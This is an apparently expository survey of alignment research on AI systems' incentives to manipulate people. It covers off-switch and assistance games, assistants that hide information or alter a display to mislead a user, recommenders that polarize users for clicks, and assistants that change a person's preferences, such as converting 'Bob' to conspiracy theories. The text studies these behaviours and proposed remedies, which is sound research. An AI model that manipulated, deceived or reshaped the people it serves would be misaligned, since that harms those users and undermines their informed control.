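The agent's reward is the operator's own utility, and if it is sure of its model, its best policy is to manipulate her. Manipulation distorts her requests, but each distorted request still corresponds to exactly one wish, so an agent that knows how to undo the distortion loses no information. In the off-switch game, by contrast, persuading her to allow everything hurt the agent because her answer no longer revealed anything. If successful decoding were worth 1, for example, the agent would manipulate her once it was more than 80% sure which operator it faced. If it is wrong about the distortion, it does the wrong thing every time, and she would have been better off if it had shut down.

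An obedient agent that ensures its operator is vigilant can still manipulate people in other ways. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating its operator into giving it more computing power. She is better off on balance, so she need not ask it to stop, even if she is vigilant.

Their conditions are also hard to put into practice. Their proposed algorithm pursues any reward subject to all three, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the person's true utility function. A designer who could write that function down would have much less need for instructions. Older proposals avoid this problem by giving the agent a compensating reward when a shutdown request arrives. This removes the agent's incentive to influence the request but doesn't motivate it to keep the person properly informed.

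### Assistants that hide information

In the off-switch game, the person already knows everything relevant to her decision. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player sees only part of the world and the assistant can affect what the person sees. In the paper, an action interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state of the world could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it.

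An assistant that shares a person's reward often has a reason to be open with her. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and lets her see its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person sees.

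The result changes if the assistant knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she is choosing from a list of ten versions of the software, and only the assistant can see which ones are incompatible with her other programs. Its best policy is to remove those from the list and let her pick any that remain.

A transition function would describe the reporting agent's omission and this assistant's in the same way, but the reporting agent left out a risk so that it would get approval, whereas this assistant leaves out options that would waste the person's time. If she knows its policy, she even learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because every version on it works. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by the whole policy in this way, at least one best pair of policies involves no interference. They also prove that the assistant need not filter the list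 if it can send her messages freely, but they expect the problem to persist in practice because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

Another example is harder to defend. A user is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both computers use ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types of machine for her, so it alters the display to make one of the computers appear to have graphics chips, and learns from her choice which type she prefers.

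A user who took this display at face value would form a false belief that the assistant intended her to form, which Akbulut and colleagues would class as deception. Emmons and colleagues prefer the word "interference", since a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. The incentive to interfere disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues object to having the assistant just ask her, because constant questions would be a burden when there are many decisions to make.

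Human error gives the assistant a further incentive to withhold information, even when neither player has private information. Suppose a user chooses between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. If she makes more mistakes when the difference is small, she will make more with the manual than with the summary whenever the better setting is worth only 1. With β at 1, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The gain is small and depends on this model of error. Still, the assistant withholds true information purely because of how it expects her to use it.

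Hiding things also has a drawback when the person knows something the assistant doesn't. Emmons and colleagues tested this in a simulated shopping game, where each product's value is the sum of one quality that only the person can see and one that only the assistant can see. By hiding a product, the assistant gives her information about the quality she can't see, but it also prevents her from judging the one she can. They found that the assistant had a stronger incentive to hide products when it had more private information.

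### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* uses a simplified version of the building game *Minecraft* with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person has a plan for a house, and an assistant helps build the house without seeing the plan. The reward is +1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

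A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, the clearest pattern it could learn was that placing blocks usually lost points, so it built little or nothing. Even the best version built about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to look ahead. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks she had to place or remove from 200 to 158.

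The researchers also tried to make one reward-based variant more active by rewarding it only for the blocks it placed. They note that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The other difficulty was simulating the person. Models that chose nearly optimal actions predicted real players badly and built much faster than real players did. Models that imitated 18 recorded sessions with five players predicted individual moves well, but small errors accumulated. After ten minutes, the best of these models had finished only about 41% of the house, compared with 80% for real players. The researchers got the best results from a model that combined imitation with planning. It finished 75% of the house, and they used it to train their final assistant.

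In a study with real people, each participant built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the rest.

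This shows that an assistant trained with a good enough model of people can help real ones. It provides little evidence about whether the assistant would accept shutdown or avoid manipulation, because the game has no switch for it to disable and no way for it to mislead the player. The player's goal is also a blueprint that stays the same throughout the game.

The researchers suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user who has a written description of a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The judge would still give a low reward to an assistant that had merely convinced the simulated user it had succeeded. But the description would have to be complete before the conversation began, just as θ is fixed before an assistance game starts. If the user learned something during the conversation and had good reason to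 want a different result, the judge would still score the assistant against the original description.

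## The recommender system: a user's opinions in a causal diagram

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts or videos people see on a platform. Unlike the person's goal in an assistance game, its users' opinions can change because of what it shows them. If it gets a reward for every click, and people with some opinions click more than others, it may get more reward by changing people's opinions than by showing them posts that suit the opinions they already have.

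An ordinary MDP represents any influence the recommender has on a user's opinions only implicitly, in the probability of each click after each series of posts. A causal influence diagram represents those opinions as a separate variable, so a designer can check whether the recommender could gain by changing them.

### The test for a control incentive

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. There are three kinds of node:

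- A decision node is something the agent chooses, such as which posts to show.
- A chance node is something the agent doesn't choose directly, such as a user's opinion.
- A utility node is a quantity the agent tries to make large, such as clicks.

An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the first node's value when it decides.

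Analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses them to work out what an agent would benefit from observing or changing. In one example, an app recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its utility is her fitness. Her physical activity affects both her fitness and her step count, but the app sees only the step count.

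Under their test, an agent has an incentive to change a variable if a path of arrows leads from that variable to the utility, ignoring any observations that the agent has no use for. Physical activity passes this test, although the app can't affect how active she is in the diagram. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, pointed out that such a test overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy, because it includes changes the agent can't bring about.

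Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, therefore require the path to start at the agent's decision. An agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable X only if the diagram contains a path

decision → … → X → … → utility

that follows the arrows all the way. The agent must be able to affect X, and X must affect what the agent is trying to increase.

The test is based on a thought experiment in which the agent follows an optimal policy, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision. Every other effect of the actual decision is left alone. The agent has the incentive if, for some such replacement of X, the expected utility changes under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one choice of probabilities produces this incentive if and only if there is a path.

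### From clicks to predicted clicks

In *Agent Incentives*, the diagram of a recommender has one decision node, the posts it shows, and one utility node, the user's clicks. The recommender chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and her original opinions determine her influenced opinions. Her clicks depend on the posts and her influenced opinions.

Two paths lead from the decision to the utility:

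- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The designers intended the direct path, in which the recommender gets clicks by showing people what they like. The other path passes through the user's influenced opinions, so the recommender may have an incentive to control them. It can't have an incentive to control her original opinions, because no arrow leads from the posts to them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that if emotional users are easier to predict, the recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

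In a hypothetical example, a recommender chooses two posts to show a user one after the other. It could show two local news stories, each of which she would click with probability 0.5. Or it could show a post attacking the political party she supports, then a post defending it. She would click the attack with probability 0.3. With her original opinions she would click the defence with probability 0.4, but the attack makes her more partisan, which raises that probability to 0.9.

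| Posts | Expected clicks | Clicks predicted from her original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Two local news stories | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attack, then defence | 1.2 | 0.7 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks shows the user the attack and then the defence. If her opinions did not change, that choice would earn 0.5 fewer clicks and local news would be the better choice.

Everitt and colleagues propose replacing actual clicks with the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the new diagram, predicted clicks are the utility. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the predicted clicks. The direct path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still gets more utility by showing posts she likes, and in the example it chooses local news.

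This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If its training data came from people who often saw the defence right after the attack, the model might predict a click with probability 0.9, and the recommender would again gain by making her more partisan. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one on offer.

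Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that such a model goes out of date. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, the recommender should show her more political posts, but the model would still score posts by her old interests. Updating the model from her recent clicks would solve that problem, but the updated model would also reflect any changes in her interests that the recommender had caused. Hibbard faced the same difficulty when he had people rate the future by their present values.

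### Leaving a path out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize the predicted-clicks method. They divide the state into a "delicate" part and the rest. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action could easily damage it. A user's political beliefs may be delicate, since it might be wrong for a platform to rank beliefs at all. Her loyalty to the platform need not be delicate, because the designers may be happy for the recommender to earn it through good service.

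A path-specific objective scores an action a by

U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken some default action ā. The action has its normal effects on everything else. Whatever it does to the delicate part makes no difference to its score.

Designers can fill in Z_ā by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a rule for how the delicate part changes naturally, or by freezing that part at its present value, as the predicted-clicks method does. The counterfactual method for learning a goal, which uses the answer a parent would have given under a default policy, is also a special case of this approach. That method assumes that the hidden goal affects only how the agent scores events, but a user's opinions also affect the events themselves, because they determine what she clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the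 method can't be transferred directly to recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues drop the assumption that the hidden goal affects only scoring.

They illustrate their objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if its actions could not move him off the path. It therefore gains nothing by pushing him, and goes the long way. But if he falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

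The agent therefore has no incentive to push the person in or pull him out. Similarly, a recommender with this objective would not try to radicalize a user, but it would keep serving one who had already become radical. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider this indifference often preferable to an incentive to preserve people's preferences, which would also discourage changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

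The objective is also hard to compute. The designer needs to know how a user would respond to the posts she is shown if her opinions had developed in response to different ones. Nobody can put a real user in that position. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't identify this effect beyond a single step, although a simulation can provide it under further assumptions. Somebody must also draw the correct diagram and decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call "a complicated ethical decision".

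### Influence without an incentive

A path-specific objective removes a path from the agent's score, but posts still affect the user's opinions. Suppose another user would click any partisan post with probability 0.6, given her original opinions. Two partisan posts then have a predicted score of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for local news. The recommender shows her the partisan posts because she already likes them, and reading them still makes her more partisan.

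Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the state is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But they also warn that the content a user finds most interesting, given her current views, might happen to be the content that would radicalize her.

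A simulation tested the method with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. Copies of the most successful recommenders periodically replaced the least successful. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and the three ways of filling in Z_ā gave similar results.

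The drift did not stop, however. Even random recommendations caused some of it, because users always became more interested in what they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, because it kept showing users the same favourite topics. When users respond this way, a recommender can't make accurate recommendations without changing its users, whatever its objective.

### Simulations from 2020 to 2022

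A learning algorithm might not find a path that exists in the diagram. Krueger and colleagues, who built the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used, distinguish three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the algorithm would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the algorithm does learn it.

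Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its previous move. Defecting raises its reward now by ½ but lowers its next reward by 1, so an agent that always defects averages −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation stands for giving up some reward now to make the world more favourable later, as a recommender might do by showing a user an unpopular post that changes their opinions. The agents were trained to maximise only the current reward, so they should always have defected.

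With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. But many learned to cooperate under population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection favoured agents that had cooperated earlier, because they were now getting the benefits. Q-learning has no such selection, but in three of five runs it also produced agents that kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The reward was the same throughout, so designers can't tell from the reward alone which incentives an agent will pursue.

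The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its investments. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but was not effective in the recommender simulation. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 trials of that simulation with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and replaced the original mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not yet exploit the incentive.

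Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a strategy that looks more deliberate, which they call user tampering. Their recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for every click. A "strong left" user starts with click probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three sources. Each right-wing post she sees tends to raise her probability of clicking left-wing posts, up to a limit of 0.75. In the same way, left-wing posts tend to make right-wing users more likely to click right-wing posts.

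If the strong-left user saw only left-wing posts, she would click 12 of the 30 on average. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise her probability of clicking left-wing posts to its limit, she would click one of those ten and 15 of the 20 left-wing posts that followed, for a total of 16 clicks. This calculation is simplified, but the trained agent followed much the same plan. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to find out which side the user was on, showed her mainly posts from the opposite side until halfway through, and then showed her mainly posts from her own side. It did this to users on both sides, including some with preferences it had not encountered in training. It showed centrist posts to centrist users, whose opinions it could not affect.

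The result shows that a standard algorithm can discover such a strategy, but the researchers had built the psychological effects it relies on into the simulation. The simulation was also very small, with five kinds of user in training, and used a simpler form of Q-learning than large platforms would. Kasirzadeh and Evans say the experiment reveals less about how user tampering would appear in practice.

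### How strong is the incentive?

The test cannot distinguish a weak incentive from a strong one, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the attack in the two-post example raised the user's probability of clicking the defence only to 0.6. The expected number of clicks would be 0.9, so the recommender would do better with local news, but the diagram would be the same.

Finding a path is therefore weak evidence of a problem. A tutoring system has a path through its student's beliefs, as does almost any system that informs people and is rewarded when they act on the information. Finding no path is much stronger evidence that the incentive is absent because, if the diagram is right, no set of probabilities could create it.

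A causal diagram can be wrong because it leaves out a variable. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the photographs. A recommender that records only clicks has the same information about both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A diagram drawn from the recommender's records would have no node for interest in politics, so the test would find no path through it.

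Even where the path exists and the numbers are known, the size of the gain may not predict behaviour well, because an agent that maximizes reward will choose a slightly better policy just as readily as a much better one. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their agent with a crude recommender that showed random posts for the first third of the session and then showed only posts from the source with the most clicks per post. The crude recommender earned similar rewards without any strategy of polarizing people, though it showed them some opposing posts by chance. The learning algorithm still arrived at the polarizing strategy every time they retrained the agent.

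One can also measure how far a recommender changes people instead of how much it gains by it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a recommender goes into use. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, then compare the prediction with changes they consider safe. Their distance is

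D = Σ_t E[value of item t under induced preferences − value of item t under safe preferences]

where item t is what the user picks at step t. A large D means that people like what they get mainly because the recommender has changed them. If we count clicks as value and the user's original opinions as safe, showing the attack and then the defence has a distance of 0.5, and showing local news has a distance of 0.

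Carroll and colleagues prefer a baseline that allows people to change. They use the preferences that users would develop if a recommender showed them random items, which approximates having no recommender. In tests with simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on their measure than one that considered only the next choice. The next-choice recommender scored 40% worse than one penalized for shifting users' preferences. Using the predictive model worked almost as well as using the true rules by which the simulated users changed.

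The measure shows how strong an influence is, but it depends on which changes are counted as safe. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe changes will be complete, so the measure will penalize some harmless recommenders. For example, a recommender whose good suggestions gave a user a lasting love of chamber music would score badly, because random items would probably never have had that effect.

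Neither the test nor the distance shows why a particular system behaves as it does. That depends on intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes from control incentives. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering is closer to intention. A recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations from the same training in a world where its posts did not affect users' preferences.

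### What happens to real users

Researchers can estimate the arrow from posts to opinions by changing real people's feeds. The evidence for the effect in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is mixed. They based it partly on a 2018 field experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views could make people more polarized. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) notes that such exposure has also reduced affective polarization (hostility towards supporters of the other side), and that controlled experiments have found little evidence of people moving away from views they reject. A recommender that learned the simulated strategy might therefore fail to polarize real users, though it could still influence them in other ways.

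Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found little change in attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two of them. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced users' exposure to politically like-minded sources, and Guess and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of reshared content. Neither change measurably reduced the polarization of users' opinions.

A more recent experiment on X suggests a reason. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users in 2023 to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's science news report *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved users' opinions in a conservative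 direction. According to results quoted in a blog post with the same title as the paper, users who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

Switching the algorithm off did not have a comparable opposite effect. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, explains that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. The Facebook and Instagram experiments could not detect such an influence if it had happened before they began. This influence also limits what a designer can achieve by correcting a recommender's objective later, since the accounts users follow will continue to shape what they see.

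The experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs are fairly stable, which may therefore be right for party loyalty over seven weeks but too optimistic for opinions on current issues. The results do not show whether X's algorithm had an incentive to change those opinions. It may have promoted posts that people engaged with and shifted their views as a side effect, and a path-specific objective would not prevent that.

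Other experiments have changed the ranking itself. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's help. Moving up posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity increased affective polarization, and moving them down reduced it.

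*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms with 9,386 adult social media users, whom survey companies recruited between July and October 2024. One of the algorithms replaced posts about political and social issues with a more diverse selection, and another added news. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, including polarization, support for partisan violence, political knowledge and engagement. They present their approach as a way to reduce polarization without lowering engagement.

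In four of the five algorithms, the designers ranked posts to try to make people less polarized. This is the opposite of a path-specific objective, which would leave users' attitudes out of the score because nobody can be trusted to say what those attitudes should be. Many users would probably endorse less hostility between parties, but a platform could use the same method to move them towards any other attitude it preferred.

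## The assistant that changes what a person wants

Giving a user's opinions their own node in a causal diagram doesn't settle whether the outcome should be judged by the user's earlier opinions or their later ones. An assistant that works with the same person for years will often face this question. Suppose Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Months later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant can't obey both instructions. It may also have caused her change of mind. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it could have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her of her diet.

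*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses the example of Alice to introduce a formal model of people whose wishes change, partly because of the assistant.

### A model in which the judge can change

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. A dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has one for every state of mind the person could be in. It keeps the usual states s and actions a, and adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers everything in the person that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes

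T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the world, the person or both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

Each of these functions evaluates every possible step, including steps while the person is in another state of mind. In the same way, a sober person can have firm views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

Adding θ to the state of an ordinary MDP would predict the person's behaviour correctly, but the model would still need a single reward for each step, and someone would have to decide which θ supplies it. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen a rule for this, any DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP whose state contains the whole history. A person can therefore be treated as part of the environment even when their mind changes, though choosing the rule is difficult.

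### Converting Bob

In the paper's main example, an assistant can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step. Doing nothing leaves him as he was originally, or returns him to that state if he has been converted. These are his rewards for each action:

| | Exposure | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
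| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

The original Bob wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, which makes the DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous".

Suppose the assistant maximizes real-time reward, where Bob's state of mind at each step determines the reward for that step. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 because Bob has not yet changed, and every later exposure gives +100.

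| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for exposing him every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The assistant gets more total reward by converting Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. A recommender that learns to maximize total clicks has much the same objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

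The view that conversion is good for Bob, because one bad step is followed by many good ones, assumes that 100 points from the converted Bob are worth as much as 100 from the original. Another example from Carroll and colleagues makes this assumption look doubtful. A person in her original state rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In her influenced state, she rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, however, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The assistant therefore influences her against the wishes of both versions, because the influenced one gives higher ratings.

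Another reply is that the original Bob should rate the first exposure far below −100, since he can foresee what it leads to. But if he may lower his rating to block the conversion, the converted Bob may raise his ratings to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop adjusting. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

### Keeping to the person's original wishes

Hibbard's repaired score and the predicted-clicks method both keep the judge fixed. The initial-reward objective does the same here by scoring every step according to the person's cognitive state at the start. An assistant with this objective does not influence the original Bob.

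If the assistant first meets Bob after his conversion, though, it exposes him to conspiracy theories at every step. If he drifts back to his original views by chance, it converts him again, because the Bob it started with would have wanted that. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodically asking Bob for his preferences may not help, because the assistant has kept him in one state of mind and he will probably repeat the same preferences.

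A robot can also lock in a person's preferences by obstructing her. In one of the paper's examples, set in the *Overcooked* kitchen, the human player starts out enjoying only the delivery of finished soups, but doing any task makes her enjoy it more. A robot that follows her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from putting an onion in a pot, because she might come to enjoy it. A robot that maximizes her real-time reward has a reason to get her to like handling onions. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy. The robot could block the plates until she gives up and learns to like onions.

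Even when the judge is held fixed, the assistant can still have a reason to change the person's mind away from its starting point. In one example, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if this would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Under the initial-reward objective it does so, because the ambitious Derek values the life of a poet. Once he is living that life he dislikes it and rates every step at −10, but his new ratings don't count. The assistant gains nothing from his unhappiness itself, but it has to change him to get him what he originally wanted.

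### Influence compared with doing nothing

To judge whether an assistant influenced someone, we need to compare how she changed with how she would have changed without its influence. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy as the baseline, under which the assistant always does nothing. They call the resulting probability distribution over the series of her cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, and so on) the natural reward evolution. A policy influences her if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences her.

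This definition is broader than the control incentive of the causal diagrams, which exists only if the agent gains through the change in the person's mind. An agent whose objective is to act as randomly as possible gains nothing by changing anybody, but if its random behaviour happens to unsettle the people around it, pursuing that objective will still change them. The broader definition covers this case, as well as the accurate recommender that narrows a user's interests by showing her what she already likes. Carroll and colleagues choose it because they doubt that people's preferences are generally stable enough to withstand side effects.

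An accurate weekly report that changes the operator's mind about a project is also influence, because a cognitive state includes beliefs. Carroll and colleagues say it would be strange to call a change in belief a change in what someone wants, but existing methods for learning people's rewards can't reliably separate the two.

### How far ahead the assistant plans

An assistant's horizon is the number of steps it takes into account. Researchers have disagreed about whether a shorter horizon makes influence less likely, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects. A longer horizon allows forms of influence that take many steps. It also gives the assistant more time to make up for what it loses by influencing someone, as with Bob. But it can also bring in long-term losses that a short horizon leaves out.

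Clickbait illustrates the hidden harms. Suppose a recommender earns a hypothetical reward of 3 for showing a trusting reader clickbait and 2 for showing him an honest news story. Clickbait leaves him disillusioned, after which news earns 1 and clickbait earns 0. A recommender that maximizes reward over one step shows him clickbait. One that maximizes reward over two steps shows him news and then clickbait, which earns 5, rather than clickbait and then news, which earns 4. The longer horizon postpones the clickbait to the last step, when the loss of trust no longer affects the total. Reducing clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

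A longer horizon might also make it worthwhile to get people addicted, which a one-step recommender could not plan to do. Carroll and colleagues find no horizon that is safe in every setting. One example compares inaction, which gives a reward of 1 per step, with an influence that gives −10 in each of its first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. With a horizon of one step, the influence has no time to take effect. With two to five steps, it is possible but not worthwhile. With six to fifteen steps, it is the best policy, and with sixteen or more it is again worse than inaction.

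Their Theorem 1 covers cases where the benefits last. It assumes that the person has two cognitive states, that the outcome of every action is certain, and that a particular action moves her permanently from her original state to the other one. If the long-run average real-time reward per step is higher after this change than any policy could achieve without it, then with a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes her. The reward lost in changing her is lost only once, while the advantage grows with each step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then gains 1 point per step, the gain exceeds the loss after 1,000 steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem, because doing nothing changes him back, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem applies equally to changes that most people would welcome, such as a child coming to enjoy reading.

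It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It considered only one choice at a time, but the prediction depended on everything that would follow. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on data from its own latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the long term. They add that real platforms differ from this idealized case because their predictions are imperfect and users change for other reasons.

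### Eight rules for whose judgment counts

Changing the horizon doesn't settle which version of the person should judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and work out the best policy under each. In the table, Bob starts out unconverted and the reader starts out trusting.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Convert him | Do nothing | News, then clickbait at the last step |
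| Final | The person's at the end | Convert him | Encourage him, but stop at the last step | News |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Do nothing | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the assistant | Do nothing | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the assistant may not alter how she develops | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |
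| Myopic | The person's now, counting only the next step | Do nothing | Encourage him | Clickbait while he trusts it |
| Privileged | That of one version the designer has chosen | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version's | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |

The assistant has the most freedom to influence people under the final objective, since nobody's earlier objections count. It converts Bob even when there is only one step. Chatbots are usually trained on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles this objective.

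The natural-shifts objective matches some proposals for recommenders, including path-specific objectives. It allows for changes that would have happened anyway, so it avoids some lock-in. But in Derek's case it gives the same wrong result as the initial objective, because without the assistant's influence he would remain ambitious and so want to be a poet. The constrained objective avoids this by ruling out all influence, including good influence.

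"ParetoUD" is the researchers' own proposal, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. It allows a policy π only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as version θ judges it, and π_noop is the inaction policy. Among the policies that pass, the assistant follows one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. Applying this rule doesn't require comparing one version's points with another's.

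The rule can permit influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the assistant could encourage either choice. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. For Bob, every exposure is 110 points worse than inaction by his original standards, so even one exposure breaks the rule and only inaction is allowed. Carroll and colleagues expect the rule to often allow only inaction. They suggest that if every useful action harms somebody's interests in this sense, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

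*Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on DR-MDPs, makes the stronger criticism that robustness to every reward function makes alignment trivial unless one also says how to evaluate a change of preferences. It treats the way people's evaluations develop as part of what AI should be aligned with. Taylor's case shows that the rule is not always trivial. But each version of the person added to the list, including an idealized, better-informed one, would have a veto, so the rule becomes stricter as the model of the person becomes more complete.

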